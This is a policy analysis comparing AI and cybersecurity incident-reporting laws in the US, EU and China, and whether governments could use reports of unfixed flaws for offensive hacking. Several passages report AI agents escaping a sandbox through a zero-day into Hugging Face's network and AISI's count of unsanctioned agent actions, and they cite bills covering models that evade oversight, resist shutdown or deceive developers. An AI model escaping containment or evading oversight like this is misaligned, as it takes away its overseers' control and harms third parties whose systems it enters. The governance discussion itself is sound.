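A safety official would not have learned much from the report either. Arnold and Llerena list 12 sets of questions that outsiders needed answered, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

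Most of those answers would not help an attacker. An official could learn how many days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, or when it warned the victims, without learning how to repeat the attack. Some answers would help, such as a description of the sandbox's weak point, which might reveal an unfixed vulnerability. The state laws make reports safe to hold by leaving out nearly all detail, including much that would be harmless to share.

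OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, but let the outside investigators examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, both of which a useful incident report would have covered.

The high threshold also hides patterns. According to a comparison cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires companies to report near misses or has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Yet near misses are happening. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. Some of these were probably trivial, but a regulator that sees none of them cannot tell whether they are becoming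 more serious.

California's emergency office defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. This is reasonable, since the office would have to read and protect every report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. From January 2027, California must publish yearly totals of the incidents it has reviewed, which should help show whether companies are complying.

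Even when a company files only a short report, a government can still get the details through an investigation, like the one California's attorney general has announced into the hack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

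### Longer reports in Europe and China

The EU AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. Developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible fixes to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay".

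An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 gives companies two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report any other serious incident (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

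A voluntary code of practice sets similar deadlines for general-purpose models and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights. Companies that sign the code agree to report the chain of events, the root cause, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A European report could therefore contain much more information useful to a hacker than a Californian one.

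However, companies may not provide the most detailed material until late in the process. Sidhu and colleagues found that, on the Commission's template, companies initially have to answer little more about causes than "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" They can leave the definitive explanation for a final report. If the company has fixed the flaw by then, the European authorities get that explanation only after the flaw can no longer be exploited.

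It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported in Europe. It fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches better than any of the Act's four kinds of harm. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that exemption might cover the unreleased model.

Article 78 requires authorities to request only the information they strictly need, keep what companies submit confidential, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share it with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena welcome this because European reports could help protect Americans. The article refers to regulators, not spy agencies, but the agreement would determine whether a foreign regulator could pass on a report. The article does not expressly ban offensive use, and the Act leaves national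 security to the member states.

China handles AI incidents mostly through broader internet rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to remove it, correct the model and tell the authorities. These reports are usually about what a chatbot wrote, so they would be of little use for hacking.

China's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, matter more. They apply to organisations that run networks in China, including AI companies. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious enough incident within one hour, and most other companies within four. A report should include a preliminary cause and leads for investigators, such as the possible attacker, the attack path and existing vulnerabilities. If something like the Hugging Face breach happened in China, the company whose network the agents had entered would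 be the first required to report. Its report could contain details that no American state requires, and would reach the authorities long before most companies could release a fix.

On paper, China also has the clearest limit on what officials may do with such information. When authorities obtain information while protecting networks, its Cybersecurity Law lets them use it only for cybersecurity needs. This appears to rule out spying on a company's foreign customers, but the law's wording does not mention offensive use, and a government could define its cybersecurity needs broadly. Critics accuse a different Chinese rule, on software vulnerabilities, of supplying state hackers.

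Most other governments receive much less information. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Two federal proposals with different readers

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal reporting duty with a much lower threshold than the state laws. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer, or a loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. The developer would probably have to report a model's escape from a sandbox.

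However, companies would have to report only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, which is almost as little as California requires. The Commerce Department could add requirements by regulation but could not demand documents. As written, the bill would let the government count escapes without collecting instructions for repeating them. The bill would also replace the reporting parts of all three state laws.

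*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (Brown, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's May 2026 draft for the annual defence bill. The draft would create a programme for reporting problems in AI that the Defense Department develops, tests, buys or uses, including any exploitable weakness that could materially affect a mission or cause unauthorised behaviour. The Hugging Face breach would not have counted unless the department was involved with the system.

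This proposal would send reports of AI flaws directly to the department that contains the NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking. But the flaws would be in systems that American forces depend on, so the department would have a strong reason to fix them. It would be most tempted to keep a flaw secret if a foreign military used the same commercial model and the department could protect its own copy separately. Brown thinks broad reporting might make contractors more hesitant to show the government unfinished models. The draft offers them only modest protection, promising that a good-faith report will not by itself lead to adverse action on a contract.

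If Congress does not pass any one of these bills before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The Moran bill, clause by clause

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require far more detail. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers it covered, based on whether their models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

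A covered developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that something reportable had happened. The Secretary could shorten the deadline, and would have to require faster reports when serious harm was imminent or under way. In the X-ray program example, the company released its update on day 30, so a report on day seven would leave an exposure window of at least 23 days.

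Developers would have to report many kinds of events, most of them even if they caused no harm. These include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, and attempts to steal model weights if they had a credible chance of success. Developers would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone outside the company prevented a serious risk.

A developer would also have to report a model's capabilities if they could materially help with weapons of mass destruction or with attacks on important software and infrastructure. It would have to report a model that shows, without being prompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious security implications. The Secretary could add further categories by regulation.

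Each report would have to describe the event or capability and include, where applicable, "any known or suspected threat actor, attack vector, system vulnerability, safeguard failure" or other relevant cause or context. An attack vector is the route an attacker takes into a system. This clause is the most likely to produce information a hacker could use.

The clause is less clear about how much a company must disclose when it reports a capability. Suppose a new model has found 50 unfixed vulnerabilities in hospital software. On a narrow reading, the clause covers only what caused an incident, so the developer could report that the model is good at finding vulnerabilities without listing them. On a broad reading, the developer would have to include the list as relevant context. The Secretary could settle this by regulation, because the bill also allows the department to require any other information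 it considers appropriate.

Being deliberately vague would be risky for a company because the department could subpoena its records and impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues.

The Secretary could share reports with other agencies, "including an element of the intelligence community", where appropriate and consistent with other law. The department would not need the company's consent or have to wait for a fix. The Secretary would have to notify ten congressional leaders, including the chairs of both intelligence committees, of each report. Congress could then ask what the agencies were doing with a report, although the bill does not require anyone to tell it.

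Nearly all of the bill's protections benefit the developer. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. Trade secrets would keep their legal protection, and public-records laws would not apply. Agencies that received a report from the Commerce Department would have to follow the same rules.

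These limits address a real problem, because companies are less likely to be candid if their reports can be used to punish them. But they do not protect the hospitals running the flawed software or a foreign company whose network a spy agency might enter. The exemption from public-records laws would make it harder for those organisations to learn of the danger, and the bill does not require the department to warn them or tell the software's maker.

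Under another clause, the limits do not stop any agency from using the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk to the national security" or to public safety. The obvious purpose is defence, such as helping hospitals block an attack. But an intelligence agency could argue that breaking into a hostile state's network also prevents such a risk.

The clause does not authorise hacking, so an agency would still need legal authority from elsewhere. But an agency with that authority would hardly need the clause, because Moran's bill does not forbid offensive use.

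OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill. The bill excludes some behaviour that occurs only because a test was designed to produce it, but OpenAI had not designed its test to make the agents escape. OpenAI would have had to describe the zero-day that let the agents out and their route into Hugging Face, as far as it knew them. Engineers at the Commerce Department could have used those details to work out why the sandbox failed. If the zero-day was still unfixed, an intelligence agency that received the same report could have exploited it against anyone else running the vulnerable software.

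## China's vulnerability reporting rule and the evidence on how reports are used

Under Moran's bill, an American intelligence agency could receive a company's description of an unfixed vulnerability. China has had a comparable arrangement for ordinary software since September 2021. Researchers have documented that organisations tied to state hacking can access the reports that companies must file there. But none of the main studies traces a particular vulnerability from a report filed under the rule to an attack. The claim that China uses these reports in attacks therefore rests on inference, some of it strong.

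### What companies must report

Three Chinese agencies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the national police) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (which regulates the internet). The lawyers Duan and Xie explain that the internet regulator coordinates supervision, while the industry ministry is in overall charge of it.

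*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reprints the rule in translation. Companies that provide "network products", which include both hardware and software, must tell the industry ministry about a vulnerability in their product within two days of learning of it. They must give the product's name, model and version, and describe the vulnerability's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how widespread that harm could be. They must also fix the vulnerability promptly and warn affected users.

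If the X-ray program from the earlier examples were sold in China, the ministry would know about the missing password check by day 2, at least 28 days before any clinic had the update.

The rule does not require companies to supply a working exploit, but DeSombre Bernsen writes in *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025) that the government encourages them to upload exploit code and instructions for reproducing the problem. The rule itself encourages companies to reward people who report bugs, and encourages anyone who finds a bug to tell the product's maker.

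If a vulnerability is in a component from another supplier, the rule requires the provider to tell that supplier immediately. The text therefore does not support DeSombre Bernsen's further claim that companies must notify the government first "instead of the company" that makes the product. The rule adds a requirement to tell the government, which usually finds out before there is a fix.

Independent researchers have no express duty to report to the government, but the rule limits what they can publish. They generally have to wait until the maker has a fix, and during major national events they need the police ministry's consent. They may not exaggerate a vulnerability's severity, release tools for exploiting it, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found the X-ray bug could tell the company that sells the program, but not a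 German clinic that uses it. Once the company knew, it would have two days to tell the industry ministry.

The rule's scope is unclear. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, treats the two-day duty as current but applies it to network operators. The rule itself applies the duty to product providers and requires operators only to check and repair their systems. Scott and colleagues point out that the rule sets no minimum severity and does not specify how it applies to multinationals with offices in China. The rule also does not mention AI. An AI company's app would probably count as a network product, but it is unclear from the text whether a way around a model's safeguards would count as a vulnerability.

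When the rule came out, the law firm Garrigues put the maximum fine for a provider that failed to report at 500,000 yuan. Chinese legislators later amended the law behind the rule in October 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended version.

The rule forbids organisations and individuals to use vulnerabilities to endanger network security, but it sets no specific limit on how agencies may use the reports they receive. The only limit on that use is the Cybersecurity Law's general restriction to cybersecurity purposes.

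### Where a report goes

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council study, used Chinese government documents and membership lists to trace what happens next:

1. The company files its report in the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry passes it to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that coordinates responses to cyberattacks. The rule itself requires this.
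3. CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database and distributes data from it to partner organisations, which are supposed to use the data to protect their customers.
4. The partners include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service.

Two other partners have ties to hacking. One is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer. The other is a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence, and the university has supported military hacking campaigns. The police ministry, which gets its copy of the reports directly, hacks targets inside China.

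This is the best evidence in the case against the rule, because official documents or membership lists support each step. They show who is entitled to receive vulnerability data, and therefore that bodies with offensive missions have access to it. They do not show which reports an intelligence officer opened, how much technical detail those reports still contained by then, or whether the maker had already released a fix. Cary and Del Rosso could see only part of the ministry's system, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

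They argue that organisations with ties to hacking "would be negligent" not to use what they could see. That is a reasonable but unproven guess about how a spy agency would behave.

Reports could also reach the Ministry of State Security by less formal routes. Cary and Del Rosso obtained membership lists for four of the industry ministry's five specialised databases. Of the 103 companies listed, 48 also contribute to a separate database that the Ministry of State Security runs. The 2021 rule encourages people who find vulnerabilities to report them to that database too. These connections would make it easy to pass a report along, but they do not show that anyone has done so.

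The intelligence ministry's own database receives many vulnerabilities from partner companies, independently of the 2021 rule. It had 15 partners in 2016 and 151 in 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all three tiers and calculated that the companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including 141 critical ones. These figures are based on the membership requirements, not a count of submissions.

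A yearly total may overstate the size of the stockpile at any one time. If the makers fixed every vulnerability nine days after the ministry received it, the ministry would have about 48 usable ones on an average day (1,955 × 9 ÷ 365), of which three or four would be critical. It would have fewer if companies submitted vulnerabilities that the makers had already fixed, and more if nobody told the makers about the vulnerabilities.

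### The record before 2021

Critics expected China to misuse the 2021 rule partly because its intelligence ministry seems to have misused an older vulnerability database. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared when vulnerabilities appeared in that database with when they appeared elsewhere. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the company's statistical analysis indicated that the ministry withheld serious vulnerabilities from publication and probably passed them to its hackers. Once someone else had published a vulnerability, the ministry published it too.

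Later events made an innocent explanation for the delays, that a careful office might take longer to check the most serious bugs, less convincing. The database's monthly reports stopped in November 2017, the month Recorded Future published its findings, and the ministry wiped historical data from the site. Recorded Future reported in 2018 that China had altered public data to conceal the ministry's influence. Embarrassment might explain the cover-up, but if the office had nothing to hide, it would have been easier to explain the delays.

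This is good evidence that the ministry mixed publishing vulnerabilities with spying. It is weaker evidence about the 2021 rule, because it concerns an earlier, voluntary system and shows a statistical pattern rather than a particular report that hackers used.

The clearest case of a particular flaw being used comes from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest in which researchers hack popular products. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that China had used a prize-winning iPhone hack from the contest against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. DeSombre Bernsen writes that vulnerabilities from the contest go straight to the police ministry. This case has a known exploit, source and group of victims, which the evidence on the 2021 rule lacks. It shows that Chinese agencies are willing to use bugs that came from security research, though a company's report may not contain a finished attack,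 as a contest entry does.

### After the rule took effect

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the increase a "likely" result of the rule, according to Cary and Del Rosso. Microsoft's opinion deserves some weight because hackers constantly attack its products and it sees much of what they do. But the rule had been in force for less than a year, which Cary and Del Rosso concede is too short to establish a trend.

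Something other than the rule may also have caused the increase. Chinese groups might have used more zero-days because they had more researchers or bought more exploits, or investigators might have become better at spotting them. A better test would compare the zero-days that hackers used with those that companies reported to the ministry, and check whether the report or the attack came first. Only the Chinese government and the companies have most of that information.

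Cary and Del Rosso found another clue in CNCERT/CC's database of vulnerabilities in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred vulnerabilities there each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the industry ministry were passing researchers' findings to manufacturers, the manufacturers would release fixes and the vulnerabilities would then appear in the database. The drop suggests that the ministry was keeping some findings from manufacturers.

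There are other explanations. The database was probably waiting for a fix before publishing, and fixes may come slowly because factories and power stations cannot easily shut down for an update. Researchers may also have stopped sending in findings voluntarily once companies had to report to a different database.

One foreign manufacturer gave Cary and Del Rosso an account that fits their suspicion. It was reporting vulnerabilities in its products to the ministry but received no reports of bugs that other people had found in them, and it was getting far fewer reports from China than before. The claim comes from a single anonymous company, but it is worth taking seriously because a bug could stay a zero-day for years if the manufacturer never hears about it.

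### Whether researchers stopped telling foreign companies

If the rule scared Chinese researchers out of reporting vulnerabilities, foreign companies should have received fewer reports from them. Scott and colleagues looked for this in the public credits that companies give to people who find bugs in their products. They collected 14,740 records from Apple, 4,355 from Microsoft, 3,307 from the open-source software company Red Hat, 1,363 from VMware and 335 from F5. They looked for a fall in Chinese credits in July 2020, when a draft of the reporting duty appeared; in July 2021, when the government published the rule; and in September 2021, when it took effect.

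They found no significant change at Apple or VMware. F5 had not credited any Chinese companies in the first place.

Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations dropped from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. Scott and colleagues built a statistical model that used everyone else's credits to predict how many the Chinese organisations would otherwise have received. The model predicted about 27 a month, but the actual average was about 11, which is 61% lower (95% interval 37% to 86%).

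The rule probably did not cause the fall in Chinese credits. The security company Qihoo 360 received 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020, and only 11 afterwards. On June 5, 2020, the US Commerce Department put Qihoo on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies. Scott and colleagues think this explains most of the fall. Reports without a credited Chinese organisation rose by a similar amount, so Microsoft may have been publishing Qihoo's earlier findings without naming the company.

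Red Hat's credits to Chinese researchers fell in April 2017, more than three years before the draft. The drop again came from Qihoo, which had 115 credits before that month and 22 after it. Chinese researchers' share of the credits began to recover in August 2020, just after the draft came out.

On this evidence, the rule did not cause a large, general fall in reports to foreign companies, at least in its first year. That is mildly reassuring, because these companies could still fix the bugs reported to them. The evidence doesn't show whether the Chinese government had learned of the same bugs first, or what it did with them.

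Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j, free software that many other programs use. On November 24, 2021, he rightly reported it in a private email to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. On December 9 he warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw online. Later that month, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

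If Alibaba had told the ministry two days after it told Apache, the ministry would have known about Log4Shell for 13 days by the time Chen sent his warning. By some estimates the flaw affected a tenth of the world's digital systems, so knowing about it early would have been very valuable to hackers. It would have been valuable to defenders too, and a ministry that protects China's networks had good reason to be angry at finding out late.

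The ministry may not have been enforcing the 2021 rule. Scott and colleagues cite an anonymous source and *The Wall Street Journal* for the view that it more likely relied on Alibaba's partnership contract. The penalty is solid evidence that officials wanted early notice and would punish a very large company for failing to give it, but it doesn't show why they wanted it.

### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

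Microsoft fixes most of its vulnerabilities in a monthly update. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, it gives selected security companies details of the vulnerabilities in advance so that they can protect their customers. A Chinese member could pass those details to its government before the fix came out.

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They hit dozens of government agencies and companies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), Microsoft investigated whether a leak from the programme had led to the attacks. It then cut back what it shares with members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government.

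*After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that those members could previously get exploit code but now receive only general written descriptions. Microsoft's current terms give them the descriptions six hours before the monthly update, while other members get between 24 hours' and five days' notice.

Neither Bloomberg nor Paganini establishes that there was a leak. If there was one, a dishonest employee or a break-in at a member company could have caused it, even without the reporting rule. The change does show that Microsoft no longer thought giving Chinese companies detailed warnings was worth the risk. It had kept sharing them for almost four years after the rule took effect, so the SharePoint attacks, not the rule alone, seem to have changed its mind.

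Microsoft's customers in China lose most directly, because their security companies now have less time to prepare. Other countries could face the same problem, since Microsoft's terms do not name China and apply to members under any "Mandatory Disclosure policy or laws". If Congress passed Moran's bill and Microsoft decided that it counted as such a law, the American security companies covered by the bill could have only six hours to prepare.

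### Where else China gets its zero-days

China had good sources of zero-days before the rule took effect in September 2021, so it is hard to know how much the rule added. That January, a Chinese group began exploiting a vulnerability in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Two days later, a Taiwanese researcher reported the same bug to Microsoft. The group may have found it independently or stolen the researcher's work. Several other Chinese groups were using the exploit before Microsoft released a fix on March 2, and mass attacks began the next day.

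DeSombre Bernsen's study is the most detailed recent comparison of how the United States and China acquire zero-days. She interviewed about 30 people between December 2024 and March 2025, including current and former officials and founders of companies that sell exploits. They described the two countries' markets as very different.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Defence contractors, small specialist companies and foreign researchers | Security companies, universities, contests and government databases |
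| Vulnerability reports | Mostly voluntary | Compulsory for product providers |
| Size of contests | About 2,000 people in the main government-backed contest | Over 11,000 on average in each of the ten largest |
| Choice of exploits | Reliable and hard to detect, so expensive | Less concern about detection |
| After someone discovers an exploit | Agencies tend to stop using it | More hacking groups get access to it |
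| Large technology companies | Make exploits harder to build and use | Often help the state find or build them |

American agencies often buy bugs through middlemen, which raises the price. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a good bug for $100,000 and the government might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Developing an exploit for a widely used product takes six to 18 months of full-time work. A US agency that buys one must normally put it through the equities process, which could lead the government to tell the product's maker about the flaw. Compulsory reports give China a free head start, although its hackers may still need months to develop an exploit.

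The Chinese half of the comparison is less reliable. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, calls the American half excellent but says the Chinese half describes what Americans think about China's system, because DeSombre Bernsen did not get her information directly from Chinese experts, which he admits would have been difficult. Her account of how Chinese groups share exploits also relies partly on interviews with people who study China from outside, though the Exchange attacks fit it well.

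The growth of China's security industry could account for much of the rise in zero-day use that Microsoft blamed on the rule. Around 2018, China stopped its best hackers from competing abroad and built up contests at home, some of which supply the state with vulnerabilities. It also began holding contests for software that finds and exploits vulnerabilities automatically. By 2021, a Huawei AI tool was a major contributor to Linux, mostly by fixing previously unknown vulnerabilities. As AI models get better at finding bugs, any further rise in Chinese zero-day use will be even weaker evidence of the rule's effect.

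Chinese researchers also share some of what they find with foreign companies. They accounted for 27% of the vulnerabilities reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Google's Android and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023. Some of the companies they work for have links to Chinese intelligence. American experts suspect that the security services allow this reporting because talented hackers want international recognition and might otherwise leave the field. The services may also not want or need most of these bugs.

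### China's case for the rule

The rule's stated purpose is the ordinary one of regulating how people find, report, fix and publish vulnerabilities, and preventing security risks. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of an earlier draft, the stated aim is similarly to carry out the Cybersecurity Law and manage vulnerabilities better.

Parts of the system do serve defensive purposes. The industry ministry's database for mobile apps has a team that helps companies repair their apps, and many Chinese apps badly need this help. If security companies can read all the reports, they can update their products to detect attacks on a vulnerability before the software's maker releases a fix. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access, but say it would give China a significant defensive advantage over the United States.

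Cary and Del Rosso still doubt that defence is the main motive. They cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that makers took nine days to fix a reported vulnerability in 2018 and 2019, which leaves a government little time to protect anyone. But this short window also limits attackers. If the ministry hears of a vulnerability on day 2 and the fix comes out on day 9, its hackers have at most seven days to use it before the fix.

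Seven days may be enough for an attacker, who needs to get into only one of the networks a defender has to protect. Hackers can also keep using a vulnerability against organisations that are slow to install the fix, as Chinese groups often do. Nine days is a general figure, and the bugs that matter most for a stockpile are the unusual ones that take months to fix. For those bugs, the rule could be very useful both to people defending Chinese networks and to people attacking foreign ones.

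A government that wanted the reports only for defense could withhold them from its intelligence service until a fix was available. China has apparently not done this, and it has made it illegal for researchers to warn most people abroad before then. These choices do not prove that its hackers exploit the reports, but they are hard to explain if the only goal was to protect users.

Cary and Del Rosso advise the United States not to copy China's system. They argue that requiring companies to tell CISA whatever they tell China would achieve nothing, because the US government has neither the authority nor the capacity to defend private networks. They say a central database of vulnerabilities and intrusions would also attract foreign spies, who could use it to learn which of their operations defenders had noticed.

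## What Europe, the United States and Australia let governments do with cyber reports

Since September 11, 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union have had to tell the government about unfixed flaws, as companies in China must, but only once hackers are using the flaw. The EU did not forbid governments to use these reports for hacking, although experts and civil society groups asked it to. American law comes close to forbidding this for other kinds of cyber report. Australia has put limits on its signals intelligence agency, but these limits mostly protect the companies that report.

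### Flaws that hackers are already using

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as baby monitors, smart locks and phone apps. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product if it learns of "reliable evidence" that an attacker has used the flaw to get into a system without the owner's permission. China's rule is much broader and covers any vulnerability a company learns of in its product.

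Suppose the company behind the imaginary X-ray program sells it in Europe, and the program counts as ordinary storage software rather than a medical device, which the Act does not cover. If a researcher finds the missing password check and tells the company, the company does not have to tell any government. If the company later sees in its logs that a thief has been downloading X-rays, it must send a first warning within 24 hours.

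This makes European reports of little use for stockpiling. By the time a government hears of a flaw, at least one attacker knows about it and the manufacturer has a strong reason to fix it. The manufacturer must also warn affected users. A state could still use the same attack for a few weeks, or longer against organisations that are slow to update.

A government might also learn from a report that its own spies have been discovered. If a member state's intelligence service exploited a flaw in a product on sale in that state, the manufacturer's report would go to the state's cybersecurity team. If the team told the spies, they could hide the evidence and switch to another flaw. The Act does not define "malicious actor", so it is also unclear whether a company would have to report police who used a flaw with a warrant.

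The Act covers some AI products. An AI app that people install is software, and the developer's servers count as part of the product if the app cannot work without them. The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. That might include a way around a model's safeguards, but the wording does not settle the question.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker planting malicious code in the system a company uses to send out updates.

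### What each notice contains

The company reports an exploited vulnerability in stages.

| Notice | Deadline | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company learns of the exploitation | EU countries where the product is on sale |
| Notification | 72 hours after the company learns of it | The product, the general nature of the flaw and exploit, protective steps, and how sensitive the information is |
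| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Description of the flaw, its severity and impact, any known attacker, and details of the fix |

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

If the X-ray company learns of the thefts on day 0, its early warning is due on day 1 and its notification on day 3. If it releases the update on day 30, its final report is due by day 44. Governments therefore know about the flaw for 29 days before the update is released, though they may have only a general description of it. A clinic that takes three weeks to install the update remains exposed until day 51, seven days after the final report is due.

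The full description could arrive sooner, because the 14 days start when any "corrective or mitigating measure" is available. If the company told clinics on day 4 to disconnect the program from the internet, its final report would be due on day 18, 12 days before the update.

For a severe incident, the company must send a final report within a month of its 72-hour notice, whether or not a fix is available. The report must describe the incident in detail, including its likely root cause. The national team can ask for progress reports in the meantime.

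### Who receives the notices

Companies file their notices on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each notice normally goes to ENISA and, at the same time, to a national response team, which helps organisations prevent and deal with cyberattacks. The team is usually the one in the country where the company makes its cybersecurity decisions.

The first team must pass the notice "without delay" to the teams in every other EU country where the product is on sale. If the product is sold throughout the EU, the notice reaches 27 national teams and ENISA. National teams also give market regulators the information they need to enforce the Act. ENISA may send relevant notices to the EU's network for managing large cyber crises.

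Notices could also leave the EU, because the Commission and member states may exchange sensitive information with authorities in other countries if they have a confidentiality agreement that gives adequate protection. As with the EU's AI Act, the protection depends largely on what the agreement lets the foreign authority do.

Until a fix or workaround exists, ENISA and the national teams may share information about a flaw only under strict security rules and with people who need to know. An intelligence officer with a plausible reason might qualify. The reporting articles do not require a national team to be separate from its country's intelligence service.

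### What critics wanted to change

Two open letters criticised the reporting duty while the EU was still negotiating the Act. At least eleven civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Eclipse Foundation, signed the first, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), in June. The second followed in October with the backing of 56 experts, by EFF's count, from organisations such as Google, Trend Micro and Citizen Lab.

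In R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), the experts mainly objected that dozens of agencies would get "a real-time database of software with unmitigated vulnerabilities". They feared that governments could use the flaws for spying, that criminals or foreign states could steal the database, and that manufacturers might become less willing to hear from researchers if each tip set off a round of official notices.

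The more recipients a notice has, the greater the risk of theft. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a particular notice, independently of the others. With 28 recipients, the chance of a leak is about 2.8%. Across 100 such notices, at least one leak would be very likely. The real chances are unknown, and some teams will be much better at keeping secrets than others.

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Balancing risk*, a statement from an alliance of technology companies, adds that less capable governments might copy the rule. It also argues that no government agency can help write a fix. That is usually true, but a national team could help in other ways, such as telling hospitals to block outside access to the X-ray program.

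The letters made overlapping requests, and the EU granted some of them.

| Request | What the critics proposed | Final rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail | No technical details that would let someone reconstruct an unfixed flaw | General description at first, fuller one later | Mostly granted |
| No offensive use | An express ban on use for intelligence, surveillance or attack | No ban in the articles on reporting or confidentiality | Refused |
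| Time to fix | Typically 90 days (June), or no report until a fix is public (October) | First warning still due within 24 hours | Mostly refused |
| Protection for good-faith research | No duty to report a flaw that only honest researchers have exploited | No such duty | Granted |

The critics may not have caused the limits on detail. The experts acknowledged in October that the draft already did not require a full technical assessment. They thought this gave too little protection, because a skilled person could reconstruct a vulnerability just from knowing it existed.

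The EU had a reasonable case for refusing to delay reports until a fix is ready. Hackers are already attacking people when the duty to report begins, so a delay could leave governments unable to help for weeks. But manufacturers must warn the victims anyway, which weakens the case. Early notice to governments helps most when a manufacturer is slow or cannot reach its customers. The Act lets national teams warn users directly if the manufacturer fails to do so in time.

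Refusing the ban on offensive use is harder to justify, because the ban would not have hindered defenders. The EU may have wanted to avoid a dispute over its powers, since member states are responsible for their own national security and the Act expressly preserves that responsibility. The Act describes the purpose of the notices as defensive, so using one to hack a foreign clinic would go against that purpose, but a statement of purpose is much weaker than a prohibition.

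### When a national team can hold a notice back

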